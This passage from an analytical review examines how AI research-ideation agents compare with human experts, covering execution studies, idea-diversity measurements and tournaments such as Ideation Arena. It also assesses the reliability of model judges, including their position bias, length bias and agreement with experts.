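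The agent's ideas seemed slightly less feasible than the experts', but the study was too small to be sure. Given the spread of the scores, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8 points in the experts' favour to 0.3 points in the agent's. Reviewers found the ideas the agent itself chose more original than the experts' ideas, but gave the two groups almost the same overall score.

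The hand-picked ideas scored higher overall than the experts' ideas. The lead was 0.66 points when analysed by review or by reviewer, and it was significant in both cases. When analysed by idea, it was 0.63 points and narrowly missed significance. Having an experienced researcher choose among the agent's proposals thus raised the overall score by about half a point, more than the difference between the agent's own choices and the experts' ideas. But this result measures the agent and the researcher together.

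The experts may also have been capable of better ideas. In a survey afterwards, 37 of the 49 writers said they had come up with their idea during the study, and 12 had it already. On average, they placed it in the top 43% of ideas they had worked on in the past. The study therefore compared roughly typical ideas from experts with the ideas the agent ranked highest in a pool of about 200. That is a fair test of what each can supply at short notice, since producing a large pool is one of the agent's advantages. It does not show how the agent's ideas would compare with ones that experts had chosen to spend a year on.

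The reviewers' agreement was 56.1%, only slightly above the 50% expected by chance, which also limits the study. An average over 49 ideas can still be fairly precise because many random errors cancel out, but the score of any single idea, based on two to four reviews, is much less reliable.

### The same ideas after execution

Si and colleagues preregistered the design and hypotheses of the execution study. Forty-three researchers completed projects, 19 based on experts' ideas and 24 on the agent's. Each participant named their preferred topics and received a random idea on one of them, without learning whether a person or a model had written it. They had three months and could change experimental details but not the proposed method.

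Fifty-eight reviewers then wrote 181 blind reviews of the resulting papers and code, four or five per project, and took 52.5 minutes over each on average. The review form closely followed the earlier one, so the team could compare the same ideas before and after execution:

| Criterion | Experts: before | Experts: after | Change | Agent: before | Agent: after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
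| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | −0.01 | 5.78 | 4.73 | −1.05 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | +0.08 | 5.65 | 3.90 | −1.76 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | −0.05 | 6.00 | 4.13 | −1.88 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | −0.63 | 5.38 | 3.41 | −1.98 |

After execution, scores fell significantly more for the agent's ideas than for the experts' ideas on all four criteria. For effectiveness, the first reviewers had predicted how well each method would work, while the second group saw the results. On average, the predictions were almost exactly right for the experts' ideas but nearly two points too high for the agent's ideas. The agent's ideas averaged 4.13 for effectiveness after execution, which is between the scores for methods that mostly matched existing ones and methods with mixed results.

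After execution, the experts' ideas had higher average scores on every criterion, but whether the lead is statistically significant depends on whether the analysis counts reviews or ideas. When every review counts separately, the experts' ideas score significantly higher on excitement, effectiveness, soundness and overall quality, but not on novelty. When each idea counts once, none of the differences on the four criteria in the table is significant. The second analysis is safer because four or five reviews of the same paper are not independent evidence about agents' ideas in general. With only 43 projects, there is too little data to distinguish a tie from a modest advantage for the experts.

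Neither group did well in absolute terms. On the review form, an overall score of 4 meant acceptable work that was not good enough for a major AI conference, and 3 meant a clear rejection. Scores varied considerably within both groups. In a random selection of eight projects, the averages ranged from 2.3 to 5.0 for the agent's ideas and from 3.0 to 5.3 for the experts'. Several participants later developed their projects into papers and submitted them.

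The early scores also predicted poorly which ideas would succeed. For the agent's ideas, the correlation between the scores before and after execution was −0.02 for novelty, −0.32 for excitement, 0.17 for effectiveness and −0.09 overall. For the experts' ideas, the figures were −0.08, 0.21, 0.02 and 0.16. With so few projects, a correlation would have to be stronger than about 0.4 to be distinguishable from chance, so even the −0.32 is not good evidence that exciting proposals turn out worse. Weak correlations are to be expected when reviewers of the proposals agree so little, but a laboratory using those scores to decide which project to fund would have gained little or nothing.

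### Why the agent's scores fell further

One possible explanation is that the people working on the agent's ideas did a worse job. They spent 94 hours on average, compared with 113 for the experts' ideas, but they were somewhat more familiar with their topics and had published about as many papers. Reviewers rated both groups' code 3.58 out of 5 and found the projects almost equally faithful to the original ideas, at 6.42 for the agent's and 6.48 for the experts'.

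The soundness scores are less conclusive. Projects based on the agent's ideas averaged 4.73, compared with 5.38 for those based on experts' ideas, but the form asked reviewers to consider whether the project was "well-executed", so either a flawed experiment plan or careless work would lower the score. Dropouts could also bias the comparison. Of the 66 people who started, 23 did not finish. One stopped because the idea was too vague, and the rest gave personal reasons. If people were more likely to quit for such reasons when a project was going badly, the completed projects would not be a random sample of those started.

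Changes to the ideas explain even less. Participants made 2.9 changes per expert idea and 3.1 per agent idea. The agent's plans more often needed different datasets or measurements, and one named a dataset that did not exist. The most damaging change was probably replacing human evaluation with automatic evaluation, which happened in six of the agent's projects. One of the original plans had native speakers judge whether a model adapted its language to their culture. An early reviewer considered this a major potential contribution, and a later reviewer criticised the finished paper for lacking such judgments. But when Si and colleagues excluded all six projects, the agent's scores fell slightly more on average, with the overall score dropping by 2.01 points instead of 1.98.

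Reviewers also applied stricter standards once they had results to examine. This probably explains why the overall score of the experts' ideas fell by 0.63 points even though their other three scores hardly moved. If the stricter standards had lowered every idea's score equally, the agent's ideas would also have lost 0.63 points, but they lost 1.98. The standards can explain the rest only if they lowered the scores of the agent's ideas more, for instance because those proposals had more weaknesses that only an experiment could reveal. One of the agent's methods, meant to make chatbots more empathetic, did not clearly outperform a simple instruction to be empathetic, which reviewers could not have known from the proposal alone.

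Another possible cause is regression to the mean. Ideas with unusually high scores have often been lucky in their reviewers, and new reviewers will tend to score them closer to the average. The expected later score is

group average + *r* × (early score − group average),

where *r* is the reliability of the early score, from 0 (pure luck) to 1 (no luck).

The agent's ideas that researchers executed had started with high scores, averaging 6.00 for expected effectiveness, compared with 5.48 for all 49 of the agent's own choices. The experts' executed ideas had started low, at 4.83 compared with 5.10 for the full set. If differences in early scores within each group were pure luck, the agent's ideas would fall by 0.52 points and the experts' would rise by 0.27. That would account for 0.79 of the 1.83 points by which the two groups' changes differed, or 43%. The same calculation gives 48% for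 the overall score, 34% for excitement and 10% for novelty. These are upper limits, since the differences were presumably not all luck. The shares would also be smaller if the hand-picked ideas were the baseline, because their averages were closer to those of the executed ideas.

This calculation compares each group with its own average, so it leaves open whether the agent's higher average was itself luck. The difference between the two groups' changes is the sum of the agent's lead before execution and its deficit after it. For effectiveness, the lead was 1.17 points and the deficit 0.66, for a total of 1.83. The deficit is not statistically significant when each idea counts once. The study therefore provides stronger evidence that the agent's lead disappeared than that its ideas were worse.

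The lost lead in novelty is hard to attribute to chance, because the lead had been significant in all three tests on the full set of ideas. The drop in novelty scores is also strange, since running an experiment doesn't change how much a method differs from earlier ones. One explanation that seems plausible is that a finished paper describes the method in more detail, which may make its resemblance to earlier work easier to see. Another is that reviewers who are disappointed by the results may mark a paper down on everything. The second explanation fits the 0.81 correlation between changes in ideas' novelty scores and changes in their overall scores.

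These checks suggest that reviewers had overrated the agent's proposals and that regression to the mean made the fall look larger than it was. They do not rule out that weaker execution also contributed.

### Experts and newer models

Both Stanford studies used ideas from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now several generations old. No study appears to have repeated their design with a model from 2025 or 2026. Chen and colleagues later ran Ideation Arena, a tournament in which researchers compared ideas from newer systems, but they did not commission experts to write proposals on the same topics.

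Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) make the closest comparison in *IdeaTaste*. They gave agents access to the literature up to the end of 2025 in four areas of AI research and had them write proposals. Eleven people with reviewing experience then scored 96 of these proposals, 16 from each of six models, and 96 papers from 2026 without knowing which was which. The table converts all scores to a scale from 0 to 100 and includes the highest-rated model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

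| Criterion | 2026 papers | Average of the six models | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soundness | 49.8 | 38.5 | 51.0 |
| Presentation | 62.5 | 58.2 | 75.0 |
| Contribution | 54.0 | 45.3 | 63.5 |
| Feasibility | 75.4 | 63.8 | 67.2 |
| Expected success | 70.7 | 50.4 | 61.7 |
| Overall | 49.5 | 38.5 | 46.9 |

The papers led by the most on expected success and by the least on presentation. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored higher than the papers on three criteria but lower on feasibility and expected success. Its scores come from only 32 reviews, and as the best of six models it probably benefited from some luck.

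This differs from the first Stanford study, in which reviewers scored the agent's ideas slightly higher than the experts' for expected effectiveness. But the human ideas here came from finished papers, which take months of work and whose authors may have abandoned several worse ideas along the way. The reviewers also saw each document's title and abstract, and a paper's abstract usually reports its results. A reader who knows that a method worked will naturally rate its chances highly.

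The reviewers could also often guess the source, labelling the proposals as AI-generated in 86% of reviews, compared with 39% for the papers. Any prejudice against AI writing could have affected the scores, which was less of a risk in the Stanford study. Several of the six models are also small or inexpensive, and none is among the strongest available, so the result is weak evidence of what the best current models can do.

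Zhong and colleagues also compared more than 90,000 proposals with research that people later published in 2026. A language model checked whether a paper and a proposal had the same problem, motivation, approach and research plan, giving more weight to features that papers seldom share. On average, the agents' proposals matched the 2026 papers only 18% as often as those papers matched one another. Using up to 17 times as many proposals barely helped.

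The agents found the same problems far more often than the same solutions. In one case, a paper and two proposals dealt with language models made of many subnetworks, only some of which are needed for each word. Loading a subnetwork into memory takes time. The paper's method was to retrain the part of the model that chooses subnetworks so that it would reuse recent ones. One proposal took the same approach, but the other left the model unchanged and tried to predict which subnetworks to load next.

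A proposal that matches no existing paper could still be a good idea that no one has tried. To test this possibility, researchers included equal numbers of proposals with and without a matching paper in the expert review. Proposals without a match scored 46.6 for expected success, compared with 54.2 for those with a match. Their overall scores were almost the same, at 37.9 and 39.2. These results give little evidence that the unmatched ideas were overlooked opportunities. But matching is not a measure of quality, since Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas of the six models and received the lowest ratings from the reviewers.

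*Sci-Reasoning* (2026) reports much higher success rates on a more generous test. Models received the earlier work behind each of 77 papers selected for talks at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. Each model wrote ten ideas per paper, and GPT-5.2 judged whether any of them matched the paper's actual idea. The success rate was 49% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 43% for Claude Opus 4, 39% for GPT-5.2 and 30% for Claude Sonnet 4. Having ten attempts made a match more likely, and the reading list, which was based on the answer, removed much of the difficulty of finding a promising combination of papers. No experts compared the ideas, so the experiment does not show whether the ideas that did not match were worse than the published work.

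### How model ideas differ as a group

The Stanford agent's duplicates show that one model can run out of distinct ideas. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, from July 2026, examines whether different models also favour the same kinds of ideas. It represents human ideas with 11,683 published papers from three machine-learning conferences and *Nature Communications*, a journal that covers most of the natural sciences.

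For each paper, a language model extracted the main idea and identified four to eight earlier works that had probably inspired it. Nine language models then each used the titles and abstracts of these works to write a new idea with a motivation and a method. This gave the models and the human authors a similar starting point, although the authors knew far more than the abstracts contained.

GPT-5.4-mini assigned each idea one of seven labels for its motivation and one of seven for its method. A motivation might be a contradiction between findings, a missing explanation or a risk of failure. Two of the study's authors checked the labels on 150 papers. Their agreement with the model was 0.84 for motivations and 0.81 for methods, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

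The models overwhelmingly favoured one type of idea:

| Type of idea | Human papers | Range across nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation: connect separate bodies of work | 12.1% | 47.1% to 64.2% |
| Method: combine or unify existing approaches | 5.1% | 22.5% to 38.7% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest to the human papers in its motivations, but more than a third of its ideas would still have needed a different motivation label to match the mix in the human papers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closest in methods, where about a fifth of its ideas would have needed a different label.

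The researchers looked more closely at ideas from Qwen3-8B, a small Alibaba model, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. When they reduced each idea to one sentence, "integrate" was the main verb in 34.2% of the models' ideas and 2.4% of the human ones. Human authors much more often proposed replacing one part of an existing method, with "replace" appearing in 9.1% of their sentences and 0.9% of the models'. The two models' ideas were also more similar to each other than to the human idea from the same starting papers, so using several models may add less variety than expected.

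Both models moved further from the human pattern when they reasoned at length before answering. The share of ideas that connected separate work rose from 49.7% to 71.1% for Qwen3-8B and from 52.2% to 59.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Giving them summaries of the full papers instead of abstracts also moved both slightly further from the human pattern.

Part of the difference may come from the task, because a prompt that presents several papers and asks for gaps across them encourages the model to connect them. The researchers tried other wordings and found the same preference, but every version started from a small set of papers. The models also had to answer in a single attempt, whereas an ideation agent would search and revise. The human ideas came from papers that had passed peer review, and researchers may also have many plans for combining methods that they never publish because the combination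 does not work.

The study measures variety, so a model's mix of ideas could be far from the human mix and the ideas could still be good. GPT-5.4-mini rated Claude Sonnet 4.6's ideas as slightly more specific than the human ones on average, with less generic wording. The models' narrow range matters more to someone who wants a hundred ideas than to someone who wants one. It also limits tournaments, which can only select from the kinds of ideas the models supplied.

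### What successes in mathematics show

In mathematics, a proof can show that an idea works without relying on a reviewer's opinion. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that OpenAI released 372 mathematical results from an unreleased model on 6 October 2026. They include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, with a version for Lean, a program that checks proofs. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximate solutions is NP-hard, so probably no efficient algorithm can do it. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper almost unreadable, but said that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". Aaronson reported in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that in November, Levent Alpöge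 used Anthropic's models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, with 17.4 million lines of Lean code. Models can therefore have original ideas that solve problems specialists have worked on for decades.

These successes can't be used to work out the average quality of the model's ideas, because nobody has scored the ideas that failed. In August 2026, OpenAI's Noam Brown said that the company had tried other major problems without success, according to the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the computing used for an average result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, but that figure covers only the results in the release. OpenAI also publishes statistics on how many problems it attempted, which can give a success rate per problem but not per idea, because the model may try and abandon many ideas in a single attempt. The famous problems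 also came from people, who had already decided that they were worth solving. In the Stanford studies, the agent had to find both a problem and a method, and nearly every project it proposed would have needed an experiment to test the method.

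## A tournament judged by researchers, and model judges tested against it

In Idea Arena, a single researcher judged each pair of ideas. Ideation Arena, a separate project that Chen and colleagues released in August 2026, recruited 105 computer scientists, who made more than 6,000 blind comparisons. Two or more of them judged some of the pairs. The tournament did not include the Chain-of-Ideas agent.

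All 24 entrants were AI systems. Fourteen were language models working alone, and the other ten were agents, built from five designs that each ran on GPT-4o and on DeepSeek V3.2, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The tournament included no human-written ideas, so it does not compare AI systems with experts. Chen and colleagues could have made a rough comparison, because they had a model rewrite the published papers behind the topics as proposals, but they used these rewrites only to measure similarity.

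### How the tournament worked

Each task began with a published "seed" paper. The participating researchers listed papers they had written or recently studied and chose their fields of interest. The team sampled papers from the previous five years that matched these profiles. It kept those that introduced a method, had been cited at least ten times and listed at least ten references. This left 2,191 seed papers.

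Each entrant received the titles and abstracts of a seed paper's references, but not the seed paper, and had to propose a new method. All entrants had the same reading list and could not search for more papers, so a system could not win by finding better ones.

Many seed papers had probably appeared in the models' training data, so a model might have reproduced a seed paper's method and presented it as new. Chen and colleagues checked for this by comparing embeddings. On average, a proposal was about as similar to its seed paper (0.935) as to another system's proposal for the same task (0.933), and higher-ranked systems were no closer to the seed papers than lower-ranked ones. This makes it unlikely that memorization determined the ranking. But because nearly everything on a topic scores about 0.93, the measure could easily miss a copied method.

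The experts saw two anonymous proposals in random order and gave separate verdicts on overall quality, novelty, feasibility, significance and specificity. The team assigned tasks by self-reported expertise, but the match was loose because the experts claimed an average of almost five of the eight listed areas of computer science, and 89 of the 105 claimed natural language processing.

### Which systems the researchers preferred

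GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, came first on overall quality with an Elo rating of 1294. GPT-4o scored 830, a 464-point gap that gives GPT-5.1 an expected score of 94% against it. AI-Researcher, an agent running on DeepSeek V3.2, came second with 1277, followed by Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, both with 1221. AI companies have since released stronger models, so the order at the top is out of date.

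The number of comparisons limits how finely the ranking can separate systems. The leaderboard's totals imply 6,441 comparisons, or about 23 for each of the 276 pairs of systems. The gap between two systems therefore has a standard error of about 21 points, by the round-robin formula applied earlier to Idea Arena. GPT-5.1's 17-point lead over AI-Researcher could easily be due to chance, but its lead over GPT-4o is unlikely to be.

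The agents' results depended heavily on their design:

| System | On DeepSeek V3.2 | On GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 1100 | 830 |
| AI-Researcher | 1277 | 972 |
| Virtual Scientists | 930 | 843 |
| ResearchAgent | 911 | 839 |
| SciMON | 872 | 728 |
| MOOSE-Chem | 821 | 675 |

Tang and colleagues built AI-Researcher in 2025 to take a project from the literature to a finished paper. It is unrelated to the Stanford agent, which *Chain of Ideas* calls by the same name. Tang's system raised DeepSeek V3.2's rating by 177 points and GPT-4o's by 142. All the other designs running on DeepSeek V3.2 rated 170 to 279 points below the model alone. On the weaker GPT-4o, Virtual Scientists and ResearchAgent made almost no difference, while SciMON and MOOSE-Chem lowered the rating.

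A small trial in two other sciences produced the same order among four systems. Four biologists and four physicists each made about 50 comparisons, and both groups ranked GPT-5.1 first, then AI-Researcher on DeepSeek V3.2, then DeepSeek V3.2 alone, and GPT-4o last. The ratings are imprecise because there were so few comparisons, and in physics the confidence intervals for AI-Researcher and DeepSeek V3.2 alone overlap.

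### Agents without their search tools

The poor results for most agents do not show that language models are better off working alone. Chen and colleagues switched off all retrieval to give every entrant the same information, and retrieval is a central part of several of these designs:

| Agent | What it kept | What it lost |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Researcher | Drafting several directions, choosing one, writing a structured proposal | Literature search, coding, experiments, writing the paper |
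| Virtual Scientists | Forming a team, discussion, novelty check, review | Open literature search, networks of authors and papers |
| ResearchAgent | Problem, method and experiment, with reviewers and repeated scoring | Expansion from a core paper, literature search, related concepts |
| SciMON | Writing and revising hypotheses for novelty | Searches of a knowledge graph, citations and similar papers |
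| MOOSE-Chem | Screening papers for inspiration, refining and combining hypotheses | Its chemistry papers and the search for outside knowledge |

Without a search, SciMON can check the novelty of its drafts only against the papers supplied, so the tournament tested a reduced version of its main idea. MOOSE-Chem, which was built for chemistry, was also used outside that field. AI-Researcher lost many components too, but most of them belong to later stages of a project, such as running code, and its procedure for developing a proposal was largely unchanged.

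*ResearchAgent* (2024) shows roughly how much retrieval helped that agent. When its developers removed both the retrieved references and the related concepts, its average scores fell from 4.52 to 4.20 for research problems, from 4.28 to 4.03 for methods and from 4.18 to 3.92 for experiments. Replacing the relevant references with random ones also lowered all three scores. The agent probably lost less in Ideation Arena because it still received a relevant reading list, although it could not choose its own papers or add concepts from outside the list.

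Later results cannot fill this gap, because Ma and colleagues ran ResearchAgent with its literature sources available but did not include the underlying model on its own. A direct test would run each agent and its base model both with and without search. Until then, the tournament supports a narrower conclusion, that with a fixed reading list, most of these procedures for discussing and revising ideas did not improve on a single answer from DeepSeek V3.2.

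The format of the answers may also have hurt some agents, because a short hypothesis can lose to a complete proposal even if its central idea is better. The language models working alone received a detailed template with sections for the problem, method, experiments and expected contributions. Some of the MOOSE-Chem and SciMON entries that Chen and colleagues print as weak examples are only a paragraph or two long, and several have no problem analysis or experimental plan.

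### How noisy votes can produce a stable ranking

Chen and colleagues report that experts who judged the same comparison agreed 56.8% of the time on overall quality, counting ties as half a vote for each side. Agreement was lower on the other criteria, and lowest on feasibility, at 53.8%. A single expert's verdict is therefore weak evidence of which proposal is better.

The ranking of systems was far more stable. The team drew a random half of the experts 200 times and recalculated the ratings from their votes each time. The new rankings had an average correlation of 0.980 with the full ranking. When the team left out one area of computer science at a time, the average correlation was 0.998.

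These results are compatible because each system took part in 434 to 643 comparisons. Suppose experts prefer a system's proposals to those of an average opponent only 60% of the time. A single vote then goes against the better system four times in ten. But over 500 votes the system will win about 300, with a standard deviation of 11, so it is very unlikely to finish below 250. With half the votes it will win about 150 out of 250, with a standard deviation of about 8, which is still well above the 125 wins of an even split.

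The correlation of 0.980 is somewhat inflated because each half was compared with a ranking that included its own votes. Comparing two separate halves with each other would be a stricter test, but with this many votes their rankings would probably still be similar.

Stability shows that other experts from the same pool would produce much the same order, but that order may still not reflect the scientific value of the ideas, since a bias that most experts share would affect any half of them equally. Nobody carried out the proposals, so there are no results to check the votes against.

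Model judges can be consistent without being correct, as a study of legal reasoning illustrates. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three model judges and three people scored analyses of cases from the European Court of Human Rights. On comprehensiveness, the models agreed with one another much more than the people did, yet each model's scores correlated only weakly with the people's average (0.16 to 0.33). The models evidently shared a standard that differed from the people's.

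### Longer and more specific proposals

Experts in Ideation Arena tended to choose longer proposals. When two systems' ratings were within 100 points of each other, experts chose the longer proposal 55.8% of the time for overall quality. The figure ranged from 52.8% for novelty to 58.7% for specificity. These figures may understate the influence of length, because the ratings of systems that usually write long proposals already include any advantage from length.

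Chen and colleagues therefore also added length to the Bradley-Terry model. If *L*ᵢ and *L*ⱼ are the numbers of characters in the two proposals, the chance that system *i* wins becomes

P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ + β(ln *L*ᵢ − ln *L*ⱼ)))).

The coefficient β measures how much extra length helps, and the strengths *s* measure what remains after removing that effect. The adjusted ranking had a correlation with the original of 0.836 for overall quality and 0.750 for specificity. Adjusting for length changed the order much more than dropping half of the experts did.

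Neither ranking is clearly fairer. A proposal that explains its method and experiment needs more words than one that doesn't, and experts have good reason to prefer it. Adjusting for length removes this advantage along with any reward for padding. To separate the two, researchers could lengthen a proposal without adding information and see whether experts prefer the longer version.

Experts' ratings of overall quality also followed specificity especially closely. Across systems, all five criteria had correlations above 0.95 with one another, so they provide far fewer than five independent measurements. Experts may have formed one general impression and applied it to every criterion, or the better models may be better on all five.

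Specific details can make a proposal look better supported than it is. One of the strong examples in Chen and colleagues' paper is AI-Researcher's plan for a model that solves problems involving images and text by writing small programs. The proposal predicts gains of 8–12% on one test and 12–18% on another, a 40–60% reduction in false statements and an 80–90% reduction in human labelling. Nobody had tested the method, and the proposal gives no calculation for these numbers.

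### How well models predicted the experts' votes

Chen and colleagues also used the votes to test model judges. Their benchmark, Ideation Arena-Eval, contains more than 6,000 pairs of proposals with the experts' verdicts. All 14 language models from the tournament served as judges. They received definitions of the five criteria and had to answer "A", "B" or "Tie" for each, with no explanation. If the expert had called a tie and the judge picked a winner, the judge earned half a point.

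| Criterion | Guessing | Lowest of 14 judges | Highest of 14 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 50.6% | 59.5% | 72.6% |
| Novelty | 51.3% | 60.0% | 68.5% |
| Feasibility | 51.7% | 54.9% | 64.6% |
| Significance | 51.9% | 56.3% | 65.7% |
| Specificity | 51.1% | 58.8% | 69.3% |

Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview was the best judge of overall quality, and GPT-4o, which had served as the main judge in Idea Arena, was the worst. Models that wrote good proposals were not necessarily good judges. GPT-5.1 wrote the winning proposals but came ninth of 14 as a judge, while Gemini 3 Pro Preview's proposals came tenth in the tournament.

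The models did worst on feasibility, where only three exceeded 60%. Chen and colleagues suggest that models struggle to recognise ideas that look plausible but have flawed methods. But experts also agreed with one another least on feasibility, so some of the difficulty may come from the question itself. A vision researcher with plenty of computing power may consider a plan routine that a doctoral student would lack the computing power to carry out.

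As in Idea Arena, the entrants differed so much in strength that even the best score is less impressive than it looks. Judging by the ratings, always picking the higher-rated system's proposal would match the experts on about 73% of pairs. Gemini 3 Pro Preview did about equally well without knowing the systems' names. It may have recognised good ideas, but a judge could score well above chance just by marking down proposals as short as MOOSE-Chem's. Scores on pairs from systems of similar strength would be more informative, but Chen and colleagues do not report them.

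The same wide range of quality may help explain why GPT-4o did better here than in the first Stanford study. In that study, Si and colleagues found that GPT-4o's pairwise ranking matched reviewers only 45.0% of the time, slightly worse than guessing.

Every judge was also an entrant, so some comparisons included the judge's own proposal. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early study of chatbots, found signs that models might favour their own answers. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave itself a 25% higher one. GPT-3.5 showed no such preference, and the data were too limited to establish whether models have this bias. Chen and colleagues do not report checking for it, though it would be simple to leave out comparisons that involve a judge's own proposals.

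### Verdicts that change with the order

The order-swap test mentioned earlier covered 500 comparisons and 11 of the judges. GPT-4o was by far the least consistent on overall quality, at 45.0%. The other ten ranged from 70.6% for Mistral Large to 92.5% for Qwen3-Max. The test left out Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the best judge, because its original version was no longer available.

This invented example shows a change of verdict. An expert prefers proposal X to proposal Y. A model judge is given X first and outputs "A", meaning that X is better. It is then given Y first and outputs "A" again, which now means that Y is better. The judge has picked the first position both times, so its two verdicts contradict each other.

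If researchers average the verdicts from both orders, X gets one point from the first and none from the second, for an average of half a point, the same as a tie. The judge agrees with the expert once and disagrees once, so it also scores half a point, which is what random guessing would score on average. Averaging stops position from deciding the winner, but it can't reveal a preference if the judge doesn't have one.

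A stricter rule, which the 2023 chatbot study used, awards a win only if both orders give the same winner. The two rules differ when one of the verdicts is a tie:

| Verdict with X first | Verdict with Y first | X's score by averaging | X's score by the stricter rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | X | 1 | 1 |
| X | Tie | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| X | Y | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Both rules hide the difference between a judge that considers two proposals equally good and one that gives inconsistent verdicts. *What Proves You Wrong* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two. Four language models wrote proposals for 200 small groups of papers, and each proposal named a result that would prove it wrong. A model judge compared all 1,200 pairs in both orders. In 250 pairs, the winner changed or at least one verdict was a tie, and the team left these pairs out of the ranking and reported them separately.

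Most of these unstable verdicts involved models of similar strength. Between the top two, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, 72 of 200 pairs were unstable, compared with 16 of 200 between GPT-5.2 and the lowest-ranked model. Leaving out unstable verdicts can make a close contest look more decisive than it was, but here the ranking stayed the same when Wang and colleagues counted all 250 as ties. When they assigned the unstable pairs in the most unfavourable way, the top two models stayed above the bottom two, but the order within each half could change.

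GPT-4o was a very inconsistent judge in Ideation Arena, but its verdicts still contained useful information. Its average score over both orders was about 61.7%, and 55% of its verdicts changed with the order. If those changes were all complete reversals, those verdicts scored 50% on average, and the consistent 45% must have matched the experts about 76% of the time. The same calculation gives 68% for Qwen3-Max's consistent verdicts. This does not make GPT-4o the better judge, because it was consistent on far fewer pairs, probably the easier ones. The results suggest that asking a weak judge twice and trusting only the matching answers is reasonable, though with GPT-4o this would leave most pairs without an answer.

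Consistency also varies by criterion. In the comparison by Ma and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol kept 92.2% of its feasibility verdicts after a swap and 83.2% of its significance verdicts. Claude Opus 4.8 kept 82.3% and 73.3%. Feasibility was GPT-5.6 Sol's most stable criterion, but the older model judges in Ideation Arena, which compared different proposals, agreed with experts least on feasibility.

The results on the 500 comparisons also show that the ranking of the judges is uncertain. Claude 4.5 Sonnet came second of 14 on the full benchmark, with 68.8%, but seventh of 11 on the smaller set, with 64.6%. Kimi K2 rose from 65.1% to 70.2%. A score from 500 comparisons has a standard error of about two percentage points, so a difference of a few points between judges is weak evidence that one is better.

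### Do model judges favour length too?

The model judges in Ideation Arena favoured longer proposals about as much as the experts did. Between systems of similar strength, the models chose the longer proposal in 58.9% of decisive verdicts on overall quality, compared with 55.8% for the experts. The gap was wider on significance (62.0% for the models and 55.6% for the experts). On feasibility, the models had almost no preference for length (50.9%), while the experts favoured longer proposals (56.5%).

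Ma and colleagues found the opposite pattern. Longer proposals won only 18% to 47% of decided comparisons, depending on the judge and the criterion. The judges' prompt included an instruction to ignore length, but differences between the agents probably explain much of the result. ResearchAgent and the Chain-of-Ideas agent wrote the longest proposals, averaging about 3,300 and 2,200 words, and were also the two lowest-rated systems, so judges who preferred the other systems' ideas would tend to choose shorter proposals even if they ignored length.

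In a cleaner test, the 2023 chatbot study took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and added a reworded copy of the list to each, making the answers longer without adding information. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 preferred the padded answer 91.3% of the time, while GPT-4 preferred it only 8.7% of the time. These models are now old, so the rates are weak evidence about current judges. The same method would work well for research proposals, because it changes the length without changing the idea.

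### Can a model agree with experts more often than they agree with each other?

On overall quality, all 14 model judges matched the experts' votes more often than the reported 56.8% agreement between experts. There are several reasons to doubt that this means models judge ideas better than researchers do.

One is that a model can beat this figure just by being less erratic. Suppose one proposal in each pair is the experts' favourite, and each expert independently chooses it with probability *p*. Ignoring ties, two experts agree with probability

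*p*² + (1 − *p*)².

If each expert picks the favourite with probability *p*, agreement of 56.8% between experts implies that *p* is about 0.684. A model that always chose the favourite would therefore match an individual expert about 68.4% of the time, far more often than experts match one another, because either expert in a pair can depart from the majority view and the model never does. GPT-4 also matched people's choices more often than people matched each other's in the 2023 chatbot study (85% against 81%, leaving out ties).

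This explanation accounts for most of the judges' scores, but not Gemini 3 Pro Preview's 72.6%. If some pairs are harder than others, the highest possible score is even lower than 68.4%. A judge that correctly predicted every tie could gain at most about five points.

The 56.8% agreement between experts is also hard to reconcile with the leaderboard. The ratings differ so much between systems that experts who shared only a preference for the stronger systems would agree about 63% of the time. Real experts should agree more often, since they also respond to the individual proposals. Either the repeated comparisons were unusually difficult, or Chen and colleagues calculated the figure in a way their description does not make clear. For example, counting only identical verdicts as agreement would lower it by roughly nine points.

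Their other measure of expert agreement points to a much higher level. Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement between judges with the disagreement expected by chance:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Chen and colleagues report 0.61 for overall quality and 0.59 to 0.60 for the other criteria. They describe this as meaningful consensus, although researchers who use alpha often require at least 0.667 even for tentative conclusions.

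Chen and colleagues report 56.8% agreement between experts and an alpha of 0.61, supposedly for the same votes, but do not explain the discrepancy. If the two verdicts are equally common and there are no ties, experts would disagree on 50% of pairs by chance. The observed disagreement of 43.2% then gives an alpha of only 0.14. Treating a tie as a third verdict and requiring an exact match would raise this to about 0.27. An alpha of 0.61 would require the experts to agree on roughly 80% of pairs. If 80% is nearer the truth, every model judge falls well short of the experts.

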